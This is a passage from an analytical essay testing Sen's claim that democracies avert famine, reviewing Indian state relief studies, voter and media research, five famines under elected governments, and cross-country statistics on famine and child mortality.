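The results for elections were less consistent. States with higher turnout at the previous election spent more on relief after a given amount of flood damage, but turnout had no statistically significant effect on how food distribution responded to a poor harvest. State governments responded more strongly to poor harvests where Congress, then the dominant party, and its main rival were closely matched, but the evidence of a similar pattern for floods was borderline. Governments distributed about 15 per cent more grain in election years and the years just before them, but they did not respond more strongly to shocks in those years.

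The competition measure does not explain Maharashtra well. Of the sixteen states, it had the most one-sided politics, with Congress winning far more seats than its rivals, yet it mounted the huge relief effort of 1973. It also had the second-highest newspaper circulation. An assembly with few opposition members can evidently still press a government over a drought, and politicians may compete for credit within a ruling party as well as against other parties.

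Besley and Burgess found that richer states provided no more relief than poorer ones after allowing for lasting differences between states, which supports Sen's view that political pressure matters as well as wealth. But every state in the comparison held elections and had some free newspapers, so the results describe only the effect of having more of what they all had. The study also measures relief provided rather than lives saved, so it would not detect grain reaching the wrong people or money disappearing. Besley and Burgess have shown that newspapers probably made Indian governments more responsive, but not how many deaths this prevented.

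### What Indian voters reward

In the model, a politician helps because informed voters reward help with their votes. *Do Voters Demand Responsive Governments?* (Cole, Healy and Werker, 2012) tests whether voters do this. It matches the results of 21,532 constituency contests in Indian state elections between 1977 and 1999 with rainfall and with each state's spending on disaster relief.

Crops did best when the monsoon brought somewhat more rain than usual. For each standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) that rainfall was above or below that level, the value of crops fell by about 5 per cent and the ruling coalition lost 3.25 percentage points of the vote. That is a serious loss, because a quarter of contests were decided by 5.26 points or less. Voters blamed the state government in particular. After bad rain, local representatives from the ruling coalition lost votes, while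 those from opposition parties gained votes.

Voters punished governments for weather that no government controls. Cole and colleagues use a model to show that this may be less irrational than it sounds. A farmer who has a bad year cannot tell exactly how much of the loss came from the rain and how much from poor government, so it makes sense for the farmer to think a little worse of the government.

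A politician deciding whether to send relief cares about how many votes it will win back, and it won back few. State governments typically raised relief spending by about 19 per cent for each standard deviation of bad rain. Cole and colleagues estimate that this recovered about half a percentage point of the vote, or a seventh of what was lost to the bad weather. Half a point changes the result only in an extremely close race, and about 5 per cent of contests ended with a margin below one point.

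That estimate is less reliable than the one for rainfall, which is close to a natural experiment. Relief spending was not random, and a government that spends generously after a drought may also govern better in other ways. Cole and colleagues adjusted for economic growth and budget deficits, which barely changed the estimate. They had no relief figures below the state level, so they could not check whether relief went to the districts that needed it.

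Voters gave too much weight to recent events. Rainfall in the year before an election affected votes, but rainfall two, three or four years before had no detectable effect, and neither did relief spending two years before. If voters were simply rewarding competent governments, earlier relief should have counted too. A government that mishandles a drought early in its term can therefore expect most voters to disregard the failure at the next election. Governments may know this, since relief rose more steeply after bad rain in election years, although the difference was too imprecise to be sure of.

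These were mostly ordinary bad monsoons, and voters may remember a catastrophe for longer. An earlier draft, *Do Voters Appreciate Responsive Governments?* (Cole, Healy and Werker, 2008), compared the worst tenth of weather with the second-worst tenth.

| | Second-worst tenth | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in crop output | 8% | 12% |
| Rise in relief spending | 16% | 57% |
| Points of the vote gained from a large rise in relief (to 2.7 times its level) | 3.2 | 6.7 |

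Crop losses were 50% larger in the worst tenth, but the increase in relief was more than three times as large, and voters rewarded relief about twice as much. Cole and colleagues linked this to Sen's view that democracies deal better with conspicuous disasters than with quiet ones. They left the comparison out of the published article, so it deserves less weight than their main results. If the comparison is right, elections give governments the weakest incentive to respond when a crisis ruins families but isn't severe enough to be memorable.

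Voters' preference for visible help may also discourage prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters reward the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimate that a dollar of preparedness saves about 15 dollars of later damage, according to the abstract quoted in a 2021 Marginal Revolution blog post of the same title. In rural West Bengal, Bardhan, Mitra and colleagues, in *How do voters respond to welfare vis-à-vis public good programs?*, found that voters rewarded benefits that officials can give to one household and withhold from another, but not local public goods, even though they said they had benefited from both. Rations and relief wages are the kind of benefit these voters rewarded, unlike clean water and drainage for a whole village, although disease caused many of the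 deaths in India's famines.

### Why a slow disaster is poor news

Even a free press covers only some disasters, and other news can crowd one out by chance. In May 1999 a storm in India killed a reported 278 people the same day a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the United States sent no relief. A year earlier, a storm of similar size had struck India when there was less other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid.

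In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) showed that this was part of a pattern. They studied 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. Severe disasters attract both reporters and aid, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the influence of news. The study therefore looked at whether the Olympic Games were on and how many minutes the evening news gave to its top three items, a sign of how much else was happening. Both affect coverage but have nothing to do with how badly the victims need help.

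Only 19 per cent of disasters received American relief, and a disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to receive it. A disaster during the Games needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. A disaster when the news was busiest needed six times as many as one when it was quietest. For disasters that the networks would cover only if there was little other news, coverage raised the chance of relief by about 70 percentage points, though with a wide margin of error. The average effect of coverage across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points.

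Eisensee and Strömberg got a similar but less precise estimate after dropping the third of disasters that coincided with the busiest news each year. This is evidence against the possibility that big news distracts politicians directly, regardless of television coverage. The Olympics also seem unlikely to do so.

They also compared types of disaster. For each type, the third column of the table shows how many people would have to die, per death in a volcanic eruption, for the networks to be equally likely to cover it.

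| Type of disaster | Share covered by the networks | Deaths per volcano death for equal coverage | Share receiving American relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 | 27% |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 | 21% |
| Storm | 14% | 280 | 17% |
| Flood | 9% | 674 | 22% |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 | 12% |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 | 30% |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 | 13% |

The figure for food shortages is so large because deaths had only a modest effect on coverage. Ten times as many deaths raised the chance of coverage by roughly 14 percentage points. At the same death toll, a food shortage was 64 points less likely than an eruption to make the news, so closing the gap takes more than four tenfold increases. The precise number means little. There were only 38 food shortages in the data, and the usual margin of error on that estimate alone would allow anything from about 1,500 to about a million.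 (The article's introduction also attaches the figure of 40,000 to droughts by mistake.)

Eisensee and Strömberg's method probably makes slow disasters look less newsworthy than they are. They searched for stories from two days before a disaster began to 40 days after. That window suits an earthquake, which has an obvious starting date, but a famine may reach television only months after the harvest fails. They also excluded disasters caused by war, including some of the best-known famines. But the basic pattern has held up in newer data. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Media Coverage of Disasters*, examined 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that foreign disaster coverage favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

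Sen may still be right that newspapers cover famine more than everyday hunger, even if they cover it less than an earthquake. Foreign television is also a hard test of his argument, because American viewers can't vote in the affected country and have little reason to follow its harvests, whereas a Marathi newspaper in 1973 had readers whose own crops had failed.

Help does not always depend on television either. Droughts rarely made the American news, yet they received relief more often than earthquakes or eruptions did. Aid officials have other sources of warning. But the affected government has to want the help. Grossman (2024) argues in *No relief* that leaders who depend on foreign donors may avoid asking for humanitarian aid in a drought because the request makes them look incompetent. A drought gives a government months to prepare, so a leader who asks for food at the end of it is admitting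 that the preparations failed.

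## Which famines have happened under elected governments?

Critics of Sen's claim usually cite one or more of five episodes: the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, southern Sudan in 1986–89, Malawi in 2001–02, Niger in 2005 and north-east Nigeria in 2016. All five happened under elected governments, but they differ in how many people died, how free the elections and newspapers were, and why help came late.

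### Bihar, 1966–67

India was a democracy by any reasonable standard in 1966, so Bihar is a good test of whether a democracy can have a famine. Harvests failed across most of India two years running. Bihar, a state of more than 50 million people, harvested about 54 per cent of its 1961–65 average grain crop in 1966–67. Gaya and Patna districts grew about a fifth of a normal crop. Dreze estimated that even with massive imports, the grain available per head fell by about 30 per cent. A nutrition survey in May 1967 found that farm labourers in the worst-hit areas were eating 1,210 calories a day, compared with 2,280 in the least affected areas.

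Nobody knows how many people died in Bihar. The registered death rate was 13.9 per 1,000 people in 1967 and 10.4 in 1968. Taken at face value, the difference would mean about 180,000 extra deaths. But about three-quarters of deaths there went unregistered in the 1960s, and Maharatna suspected that officials kept changing the population figure they used to calculate the rate. In a slightly different official series, the death rate was higher in 1965 than in 1967. Another system, which followed a sample of areas, showed no noticeable rise.

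Maharatna therefore compared registered infant deaths with registered births, which does not require a population figure. In Bihar as a whole, infant mortality in 1967 was almost exactly on the trend of earlier years. But it was 25 to 31 per cent above trend in Dhanbad, Gaya, Singhbhum and Palamau, and it tended to rise most where the harvest had been worst. Maharatna found little evidence of major excess mortality but could not rule it out.

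Myhrvold-Hanssen argues that Bihar had a famine by Sen's own description, because food consumption collapsed suddenly and labourers suffered far more than farmers. This evidence shows severe hunger, but if a famine also requires many extra deaths, it remains unclear whether Bihar had one.

Newspapers covered the crisis heavily, and Myhrvold-Hanssen quotes the political scientist Paul Brass as writing that the press turned it into a "political drama". Reports of starvation put the authorities on the defensive. The government acknowledged 2,353 alleged starvation deaths across India, almost half of them in Bihar. At one point it admitted that 217 were genuine, but it later described those as suicides by "voluntary starvation". Myhrvold-Hanssen also faults Bihar's newspapers for accepting the official explanation that drought had caused a food shortage, but by Dreze's figures that explanation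 was largely correct.

By late February 1967, if not before, conditions in Bihar met the state's own criteria for declaring a famine. The government waited until 20 April to declare one, about two months before the monsoon would make relief work difficult. Dreze calls the reasons for the delay "entirely political" and links them to the general election held that February. Congress lost power in Bihar at that election, and the coalition that replaced it made the declaration, having less to lose by admitting to a famine that had begun under its rivals.

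The late declaration probably did less harm than the slow start to relief in 1966. When surveyors asked people in Bihar which months had been hard, they recorded 368 answers for January 1967 and only 14 for March. By March, the charity CARE and the UN children's agency UNICEF were feeding more than 3 million people a day through a school-meals programme. Public works, which the state's Famine Code treated as the main form of relief, employed an average of only about 440,000 people in the first half of 1967. In proportion to population, Maharashtra employed nearly eight times as many in the same months of 1973.

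India also banned private trade in grain between zones, and the ban seems to have stopped this trade in Bihar but not in Maharashtra. In August 1967 coarse rice cost more than four times as much in Bihar as in Haryana. Bihar and Maharashtra had the same national constitution and relief rules descended from the same Famine Codes, so elections and a free press cannot explain why one state did so much better than the other.

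### Malawi, 2001–02

Floods in early 2001 cut Malawi's maize harvest by about 30 per cent. Maize prices later more than quadrupled, and people mixed sawdust into their flour and ate wild roots. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, reports estimates ranging from 300 to 85,000 deaths. The lowest figure comes from an article co-written by Stephen Devereux, who had earlier suggested 1,000 to 3,000. The highest comes from Devereux and Tiba, who asked villagers about deaths from hunger and scaled up the answers to the whole country. Their method counts deaths that relatives blamed on hunger, which may not match the number of deaths above the normal level, especially in a country where at least 15 per cent of adults had HIV.

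United Nations agencies surveyed some of the worst-hit communities and found 1.9 deaths per 10,000 people a day, just below the IPC's famine threshold of two. Rubin calculates that this meant more than 250 extra deaths in a year among about 5,000 people. A national figure of 300 extra deaths therefore looks far too low, even though these communities did not represent Malawi as a whole. Rubin concludes that there were thousands of extra deaths.

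Malawi had held competitive elections since 1994. Five international observers judged the 1999 election substantially free and fair, and the losing candidates took their complaints to court. President Bakili Muluzi won 52 per cent of the vote on a turnout of 94 per cent.

Rubin found no sign that the government had censored reports of the famine, although Muluzi's supporters assaulted journalists over other stories in 2002. Newspapers were fairly free, but 43 per cent of people in one survey said they never got information from them. Most people relied on radio, and the government controlled the only national stations. Rubin considers this a flaw in an otherwise adequate system, but it seems more serious because most voters depended on the government for news about its own performance.

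The agriculture minister warned the government's donors of the crisis in August 2001 and asked them for food. In May 2002, a former deputy minister voiced concern that voters would punish the government in 2004 if it handled the famine badly. Officials had the motive that Sen describes, but the government had little money of its own. Aid paid for more than 40 per cent of the budget, and the World Bank and the IMF had attached conditions to a long series of loans.

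Donors contributed to the famine in several ways. They had advised Malawi to repay debt by selling all but about 60,000 tonnes of its 175,000-tonne grain reserve. As late as January 2002, an American early-warning service reported that the country had a food surplus, relying on inflated figures for cassava and sweet potatoes. According to Devereux and Tiba, both the Malawian government and the American aid agency had promoted cassava and so had an interest in reporting large crops. Donors were also angry about corruption and overspending. The IMF withheld 47 million dollars, and the European Union suspended 13 million and demanded another 7 million back.

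Rubin's main evidence against the donors is a comparison with 1992, when Malawi was a dictatorship and its maize harvest was less than half as large as in the famine year. No famine followed, because donors sent far more food.

| | 1992 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Maize imports (tonnes) | 347,000 | 10,000 |
| Cereal food aid (tonnes) | 234,000 | 48,000 |

The comparison shows that foreign grain could have prevented the famine, but that does not excuse Malawi's own government. Instead of keeping 60,000 tonnes, officials emptied the reserve by the summer of 2001. They exported only 35,000 tonnes and apparently sold most of the rest at home, some of it to well-connected buyers who resold it after the price rose. The original reserve was about three times the size of all the maize imports and food aid of 2002 combined. Malawians could hold their officials to account for emptying it, but they could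 not vote out the donors who were slow to replace the grain.

### Niger, 2005

The price of millet in Niger doubled between March and August 2005, and feeding centres admitted many more severely malnourished children. Cornia and Deotti (2013) argue in *Millet Prices, Public Policy and Child Malnutrition* that the poor harvest of 2004 explains little of this. They blame entitlement failure among several groups, badly functioning millet markets, and policy mistakes over food, relief and health-care charges.

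Niger's death toll is even less certain than Malawi's. The Oakland Institute, a research group that campaigns on food policy, says that thousands of children died of hunger-related causes. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Niger 2005* says that infant deaths almost certainly rose, as they do every dry season, but that the data are too thin to show by how much. It argues that the crisis was not a famine, partly because malnutrition in the same areas was nearly always above the level that aid agencies treat as an emergency. Rubin's *The Niger Famine*, however, classified it as a famine using a widely accepted method.

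The dispute was partly about the word "famine". DARA (2007), an organisation that evaluates humanitarian aid, quotes the World Food Programme as saying that Niger might have an "ongoing development crisis" rather than a famine. It also quotes the Humanitarian Policy Group's reply that avoiding the word had often suited people who wanted to excuse a slow response.

Niger had had an elected government since 1999, as Foreign Policy In Focus' *free market famine* reports. It may also have had a free press, but *Ordeal in Niger; A New Face of Hunger, Without the Old Excuses* raises the question of how newspapers could protect a country where only 17 per cent of people could read and few could afford a radio.

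President Mamadou Tandja of Niger told the BBC that his people "look well-fed". According to CounterVortex's *Niger president*, he accused opposition parties and the United Nations of exploiting the idea of a famine for political and economic gain. His complaint suggests that the opposition was raising the alarm, as Sen would expect. But Tandja had won his second term in December 2004 and the constitution barred him from a third, so he had little to fear from voters.

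At first, people had to buy relief food at subsidised prices or through a loan scheme, which did little to help families who had run out of money. A doctor told The Independent that he and others had warned the government for more than four months before it acted. His state-run clinic had to turn away patients who could not pay, and some of them died. International agencies made a similar mistake. A briefing paper quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Food Aid Begins Flowing in Niger* criticised the United Nations appeal of May 2005 for relying largely on subsidised food. By October, subsidised sales and free distribution had covered only 22 per cent of the country's food deficit, according to the Oakland Institute.

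### War in Sudan and Nigeria

The famine in southern Sudan was by far the deadliest of the five. By a common estimate, it killed about 250,000 people in 1988 alone. Sudan had elected a parliament in 1986, and newspapers in the capital, Khartoum, were fairly free. But civil war prevented voting in much of the south. Myhrvold-Hanssen notes that southerners had too few seats in the National Assembly and that the press largely ignored them.

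The government responded slowly to a natural disaster and also made the famine worse. Militias it had armed raided southern villages for cattle and drove people from their land, and both the army and the rebels obstructed relief. The government treated many of the victims as supporters of its enemy. Elections gave it no strong reason to protect them, and northern voters heard little about what was happening.

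In north-east Nigeria, the Islamist group Boko Haram destroyed farms and markets, and the army moved many people into garrison towns that aid workers could not safely reach. In December 2016 the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, a US-funded monitoring service, concluded that famine had probably occurred in the towns of Bama and Banki. It estimated at least 2,000 famine-related deaths in the Bama area between January and September. The evidence was incomplete because analysts could not carry out proper surveys.

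Nigeria was more clearly a democracy than Sudan had been. Its voters had removed a sitting president for the first time in 2015, and it had an energetic press, though reporters had little access to the worst-hit areas. As in Niger, the president's office accused aid agencies of exaggerating the hunger, in this case to attract donations. The victims were a small fraction of Nigeria's population, and many were in places where the state could not deliver relief even if it wanted to.

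### Can elections make relief worse?

Rubin argues that electoral politics can delay or distort relief. In a passage that Kofmel (2009) quotes on his blog, Rubin says that legislators may support relief only in exchange for votes on something else, or steer the money to their own districts, and that parties may spend their time blaming each other. Rubin suggests that an authoritarian government, which does not have to negotiate with other parties, might be able to mobilise resources faster.

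Bihar provides the best evidence for this view. If Dreze is right about the reasons for the delay, an approaching election gave politicians a motive to avoid the word "famine". The ban on grain trade may be another example, because it kept food cheaper for voters in states with a surplus while raising prices in Bihar. In Malawi and Niger, though, the worst mistakes had little to do with bargaining between parties. Malawi lost its reserve to corruption, and Niger's government and foreign agencies both preferred to sell food.

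Rubin's list also leaves out unelected governments. Chinese officials hid the famine of 1958–61 and blamed one another without facing any election. To show that elections do more harm than good, Rubin would have to show that they cause more delay than they prevent. Plümper and Neumayer (2009) argue in *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid* that either kind of government may find it politically rational to do nothing, but that deaths are likely to be lower in democracies. Their statistics for recent decades support this.

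The World Peace Foundation uses their argument to explain Bihar, saying that the affected population was small and had little political weight. The claim about political weight is more convincing than the one about size, since the hungriest were landless labourers in one of India's poorest states. Bihar held roughly a tenth of the country's people, and crops failed in all 17 of its districts.

### "Functioning" democracies and "substantial" famines

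Sen's defenders can reply that these countries were not functioning democracies, or that the famines were not substantial. Either reply is fair if it uses a standard chosen in advance. For democracy, that standard could be contested elections, opposition parties and a largely uncensored press.

| Case | Does the state meet the standard? | Extra deaths | Fairest defence of Sen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bihar | Yes | Unknown, perhaps few | Possibly not substantial |
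| Southern Sudan | In the north, but not in much of the south | About 250,000 in 1988 | Many victims could not vote |
| Malawi | Yes, apart from state control of radio | Probably thousands | Not substantial, on the lower estimates |
| Niger | Yes, though few people could follow the news | Unknown, perhaps thousands | Possibly not substantial |
| North-east Nigeria | Yes nationally, but not in the war zone | At least 2,000 around Bama | The state did not control the area |

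Brookings' *Democratic Governance Is Critical to Averting Famines in Africa* uses the first reply. It argues that most African countries are still consolidating their democracies, and that Malawi would have avoided famine if officials had not hoarded the reserve grain until prices rose. Brookings names institutions that researchers could assess before a famine, such as independent courts and legislatures. But its main evidence that Malawi's were deficient is how badly the state handled the famine, and by that reasoning no famine could count as evidence against Sen's claim.

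Assessments of Malawi's democracy made before the famine were more favourable. In 2000 the political scientist Larry Diamond, whom Rubin cites, counted the country among Africa's successful transitions to democracy. Sen used a looser standard for Zimbabwe, which Daniel describes as a one-party state from 1988 to 1999. Anyone who credits democracy with Zimbabwe's success must also accept Malawi's famine as a democratic failure.

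The defence is fairer for Sudan. It was already clear in 1986, well before the worst of the famine, that the war was keeping many southerners from voting. But excluding Sudan for this reason narrows Sen's claim to the idea that democracy protects people who can take part in it. That is more plausible, but it gives no reason to expect democracy to protect a minority that the majority ignores or fights.

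Which famines count as "substantial" depends on the minimum number of deaths. With a minimum of 100,000, Sudan counts, Malawi and north-east Nigeria almost certainly do not, and the evidence on Bihar is inconclusive. Maharashtra in 1973 would also count if the estimates of about 130,000 deaths are right. With a minimum of 1,000, Malawi and Nigeria count and Niger probably does. A high minimum is reasonable as long as it also applies to dictatorships, where it would exclude many smaller famines from the comparison.

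Sen's bolder 1999 claim, that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine, is therefore probably false, and Malawi is the clearest counterexample. But famines under elected governments have been rarer and usually smaller than famines under other governments, and they have clustered where the state was weak or the victims had little political influence. Sudan's death toll was a small fraction of China's, but death tolls were falling almost everywhere by the 1980s, so a fairer comparison is North Korea in the 1990s, where a famine under a dictatorship killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

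Researchers could have identified Malawi's dependence on aid from its budget before the floods, and the shortage of southern members in Sudan's parliament before 1988.

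## What do statistics across countries show?

A list of famines under elected governments shows that democracies can fail to prevent famine. To learn whether they fail less often than other governments, researchers also have to count the countries and years without a famine. Plümper and Neumayer did this for 130 developing countries between 1972 and 2000, starting from a theory of why any government might let people starve.

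### When a government gains by doing nothing

Sen stressed the support that a government loses if it ignores a famine. Plümper and Neumayer add that it also loses support by acting, because someone has to pay. If the government buys grain at home, food prices rise for everyone else. If it lets in cheap imports, farmers earn less, and public works mean higher taxes or more debt. A government that cares only about staying in power will therefore do nothing when

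*support lost by acting > support lost by doing nothing*

A government that does nothing about a disaster loses more political support when a larger share of the population is affected. In a civil war it may lose none, because the victims may already oppose it and its supporters may not want them helped.

An autocrat depends mainly on the support of a small elite, whose members rarely starve but may own farms and shops in the stricken region. The autocrat can compensate them directly and leave everyone else hungry. An elected government needs the support of too many affected voters to compensate each one, so if it acts, it will probably send relief to the whole region. Plümper and Neumayer accept that complete inaction may be more common in democracies, since an autocrat can make people outside the elite bear the cost of acting. They still expect fewer deaths in democracies because relief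 reaches more of the hungry.

Foreign food aid makes the choice easier, since the government's supporters give up nothing for it in the short run. The theory predicts that aid saves lives under both kinds of government, but saves more in democracies, where the elite should take less of it.

### Thirty-five famines

In the 2007 working paper that preceded their article, Plümper and Neumayer took most of their death tolls from EM-DAT, an international disaster database. They had full data for 2,399 country-years (one country in one year). Only 35 of these had recorded deaths from famine or drought, and 23 of those had fewer than 1,000.

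| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal famines | 9 | 26 |
| Average deaths | 43,000 | 82,000 |
| Deadliest famine | Sudan 1988 (250,000) | Bangladesh 1974 (1.5 million) |
| Average without the deadliest | about 17,000 | about 25,000 |

Slightly less than a third of the countries counted as democracies, so if the type of government made no difference, about 11 of the 35 fatal famines would have been in democracies. The actual number was 9, only slightly fewer. But famines in democracies killed about half as many people on average as those elsewhere. Much of that difference in deaths comes from Bangladesh.

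Plümper and Neumayer then used a statistical model to allow for civil war, income, rainfall, water supplies, population size and density, food aid and the share of people affected. Their main measure of democracy was a seven-point score for political rights from the research organisation Freedom House. In the model, a given change in a variable multiplies expected deaths by a fixed factor. The percentages below come from the model's coefficients and assume all else is equal.

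| Change | Effect on expected famine deaths |
|---|---|
| One more point for political rights | 54% lower |
| 100 dollars more annual income per head | 46% lower |
| One step up on a four-step scale of civil conflict | 4.7 times as high |
| 100,000 tonnes of food aid, with 16% of people affected, in a democracy | 95% lower |
| The same aid in an autocracy | 48% lower |

All three predictions held, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. With the usual margin of error, the first figure could be anywhere from 24 to 72 per cent. The estimate also implies 99 per cent fewer deaths at the top of the political rights scale than at the bottom, which 35 cases are far too few to establish. With Polity, a 21-point democracy scale that political scientists use more often, the effect was only just statistically significant, and in a simpler version of the model it was not significant. Income also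 mattered a great deal, as about 126 dollars more a year per head was associated with the same reduction in deaths as one extra point for political rights.

To check whether errors in the death counts could explain their result, Plümper and Neumayer reran the model 1,000 times, each time changing about 15 per cent of the death tolls by up to half. The effect of political rights stayed fairly stable. But the real uncertainty is much greater, since the highest estimate for Malawi's 2002 famine is nearly 300 times the lowest. The test also multiplied the recorded tolls, so any toll recorded as zero stayed at zero. It therefore could not show how the result would change if a closed state had hidden a famine completely.

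Plümper and Neumayer had to leave out North Korea, which had one of the worst famines of the period, because they lacked other data on the country. They cite an estimate of between 600,000 and a million famine deaths there from 1995 to 2000. Including North Korea would have made autocracies look worse.

A later analysis of 102 low-income and emerging countries, covering 1972 to 2006, also found significantly fewer famine deaths where political rights were stronger. It controlled for conflict, water, population density, the share of people affected and calories per head. It adds only limited support because it used the same rights score, mostly the same death tolls and many of the same years.

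The paper's new contribution was to compare governments of the same type. Among democracies, famine deaths were lower where World Bank indicators rated the government as more effective and less corrupt. Among autocracies, political stability and the public's freedom to criticise the government mattered too. The ratings were available for only a few years from 1996 onwards, which left fewer than 500 country-years to analyse. They also reflect people's perceptions, so a government might have been rated worse because it handled a famine badly.

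In *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection*, Rubin (2009) questioned how strongly democracy is linked to whether famines occur. Rubin's earlier work, which used different measures of famine, had found no systematic correlation. This need not contradict the results on deaths, because a democracy may be nearly as likely as an autocracy to have a famine but quicker to stop it. That would fit the raw figures above.

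### Censorship and the size of famines

For the World Peace Foundation, Alex de Waal compared famines with freedom of expression, using scores from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a dataset that rates countries on elections, free expression and other features. The scores run from 0 to 1 and go back to 1900. In the countries that researchers on this question have studied most, de Waal found only one famine that killed at least 100,000 people where the score was 0.5 or above, in southern Sudan in 1988. Maharashtra in 1973 might be a second, depending on its disputed death toll. De Waal notes that the Maharashtra famine struck as India was sliding into the Emergency, a period of rule by decree, but the Emergency began in June 1975, two years after the drought.

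The graphs do not adjust for income or war. They also depend on which government's score is matched to each group of victims. De Waal's exceptions include the famine in Gaza, which is matched to Israel's relatively high score even though Gaza's residents cannot vote in Israeli elections.

De Waal also found that almost everywhere early warning systems operate, the authorities try to stop them or manipulate the results. Censorship may therefore both cause famine deaths and conceal them. A famine that kills several hundred people is more likely to enter a database if reporters can visit the villages, so open countries probably record a larger share of their small famines. This makes comparisons of how often famines occur unfair to democracies. Comparisons of the largest famines are less affected, because hundreds of thousands of deaths are hard to hide forever.

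New evidence accumulates slowly. Analysts had confirmed only five famines since 2001, a World Food Programme official told Khorsandi in *WFP Global Outlook*. Counting the dead has also become harder. *Deaths from famine are rising from Sudan to Gaza* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that the United States suspended its famine early warning network in January 2025.

### War, wealth and drought as hidden causes

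Democracy and famine can be correlated even if neither affects the other. War destroys crops and blocks roads, and it also leads governments to censor newspapers and postpone elections. Wealth protects people from hunger and may help democracy to last. Researchers can adjust for war and wealth, but the adjustment is only as good as their measurements. A sample of 35 famines is also too small to adjust for many factors.

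A stricter method, like the one Besley and Burgess used for Indian states, is to compare each country with itself before and after it became more or less democratic. This works poorly for famine because most countries had no fatal famine in the period, so they have no change in famine deaths to explain.

Causation may also run the other way, with drought weakening support for democracy. *Extreme Weather Events and the Support for Democracy* (Cerkez, 2025) combined weather records with interviews of 129,002 people in 16 African countries between 2002 and 2015. It compared people interviewed in the same small area at different times and found that a severe drought reduced support for democracy by 2.56 per cent, or about 2.2 percentage points. The fall occurred only in established democracies. It was also limited to people living near Chinese-funded development projects. Cerkez interprets living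 near these projects as exposure to an alternative system of government that seemed to deliver results.

If droughts both kill people and weaken democracy, countries with more famine deaths will tend to be less democratic, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that democracy saved lives elsewhere. This bias is real but probably explains little of the difference in famine deaths, because a two-point shift in an opinion survey is unlikely to change a country's political rights score much within the same year. War is a more serious problem because it can end both elections and food deliveries within weeks.

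The famine statistics support Sen on the direction of democracy's effect, at least for deaths. It is reasonable to say that the average toll of recorded famines was about half as large in democracies, but nobody can say how much of that difference democracy caused.

### Evidence from more common deaths

Sudden natural disasters provide more cases to study than famines do. In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn compared 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Richer countries had as many disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths, and democracies also had fewer deaths. This suggests that elected governments protect people better in emergencies generally, although earthquakes and storms give political pressure much less time to work than famines do.

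Deaths of young children are more common than famines, and almost every country has some record of them. They measure everyday deprivation more than famine, but they allow before-and-after comparisons that famines do not. Using data from 1990 to 1997, *Democracy, Dictatorship, and Infant Mortality Revisited* (2003) found that infant mortality was lower in democracies than in dictatorships at the same level of development.

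Ross (2006), in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?*, argued that such results came partly from missing data. The 26 autocracies with the most gaps in their records had cut child mortality by 47 per cent between 1970 and 2000, compared with 39 per cent in the 54 autocracies with better records. Ross suggested that richer autocracies such as Saudi Arabia had less need of help from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, so nobody was pressing them for statistics. Leaving them out made autocracies look worse than they were. (Leaving out North Korea has the opposite effect on the famine results.)

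Ross used statistical estimates to fill in missing data for all 168 countries with more than 200,000 people, and compared each country with itself over time. The models adjusted for income, economic growth, population density, HIV and the worldwide fall in child deaths. With these adjustments, democracy had little or no effect on child mortality. Only one of fifteen tests reached the usual level of statistical significance. In that test, a change from complete autocracy to complete democracy lowered child mortality by about 0.2 deaths per 1,000 a year, a tenth of the rate at which the worldwide average was falling.

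Wigley and Akkoyunlu-Wigley (2017), in *The impact of democracy and media freedom on under-5 mortality, 1961–2011*, used the same precautions and reached a more favourable result. They measured democracy in 167 countries by multiplying the percentage of the population that votes by a score for political competition. They also recorded whether journalists could safely criticise the government, and adjusted for income, urbanisation, trade, and oil and gas revenue. A ten-point rise in their democracy measure was associated with child mortality about 3 per cent lower where the media were not free and 5.5 per cent lower where they were.

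Wigley and Akkoyunlu-Wigley's coefficients imply that free media are associated with lower child mortality only once the democracy measure passes about 35 points. In a fully competitive democracy where half the population votes, free media are associated with about 4 per cent fewer child deaths, compared with about 23 per cent fewer for a doubling of income. The extra benefit from free media also disappeared when they allowed for the previous year's mortality. They suggest that media freedom changes too rarely for a year-by-year test to detect its effect. That may be right, but the evidence for combining elections with a free press is still weaker than the main result suggests. This evidence is at least consistent with findings from Indian states, where governments responded more strongly to poor harvests if more people bought newspapers.

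An average can also hide large differences between countries. In *Bread and Freedom*, Harris (2014) found that hunger in 38 African countries was moderately lower where civil liberties were better protected, but had no clear link with electoral institutions. *Where has democracy helped the poor?* (2024), which Ross co-wrote, examined 61 moves to democracy separately. Early deaths fell after 21 of them, rose after 8 and did not measurably change after the other 32. Results were generally best in Europe, and neutral or harmful in Latin America. Ho, Mabeu and Pongou (2026), in *Democracy Reduces Inequality*, compared African infants within the same families between 1960 and 2016, which removes many differences between households. They found that democratisation narrowed the health gap between the most vulnerable infants and others.

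### What happens when food aid stops?

Jonas Gamso's *Hunger Rises as Food Aid Falls*, published in Food Manufacturing, describes research on 110 countries between 2000 and 2020. After sharp drops in food aid, hunger rose in autocracies but not in democracies. The share of people who were undernourished rose by about 2 percentage points in Eswatini, an absolute monarchy, after it lost aid in 2010, and fell by about 3 points in democratic Mongolia after it lost aid in 2007. Gamso's explanation is that elected leaders try harder to replace the missing food or soften the effects.

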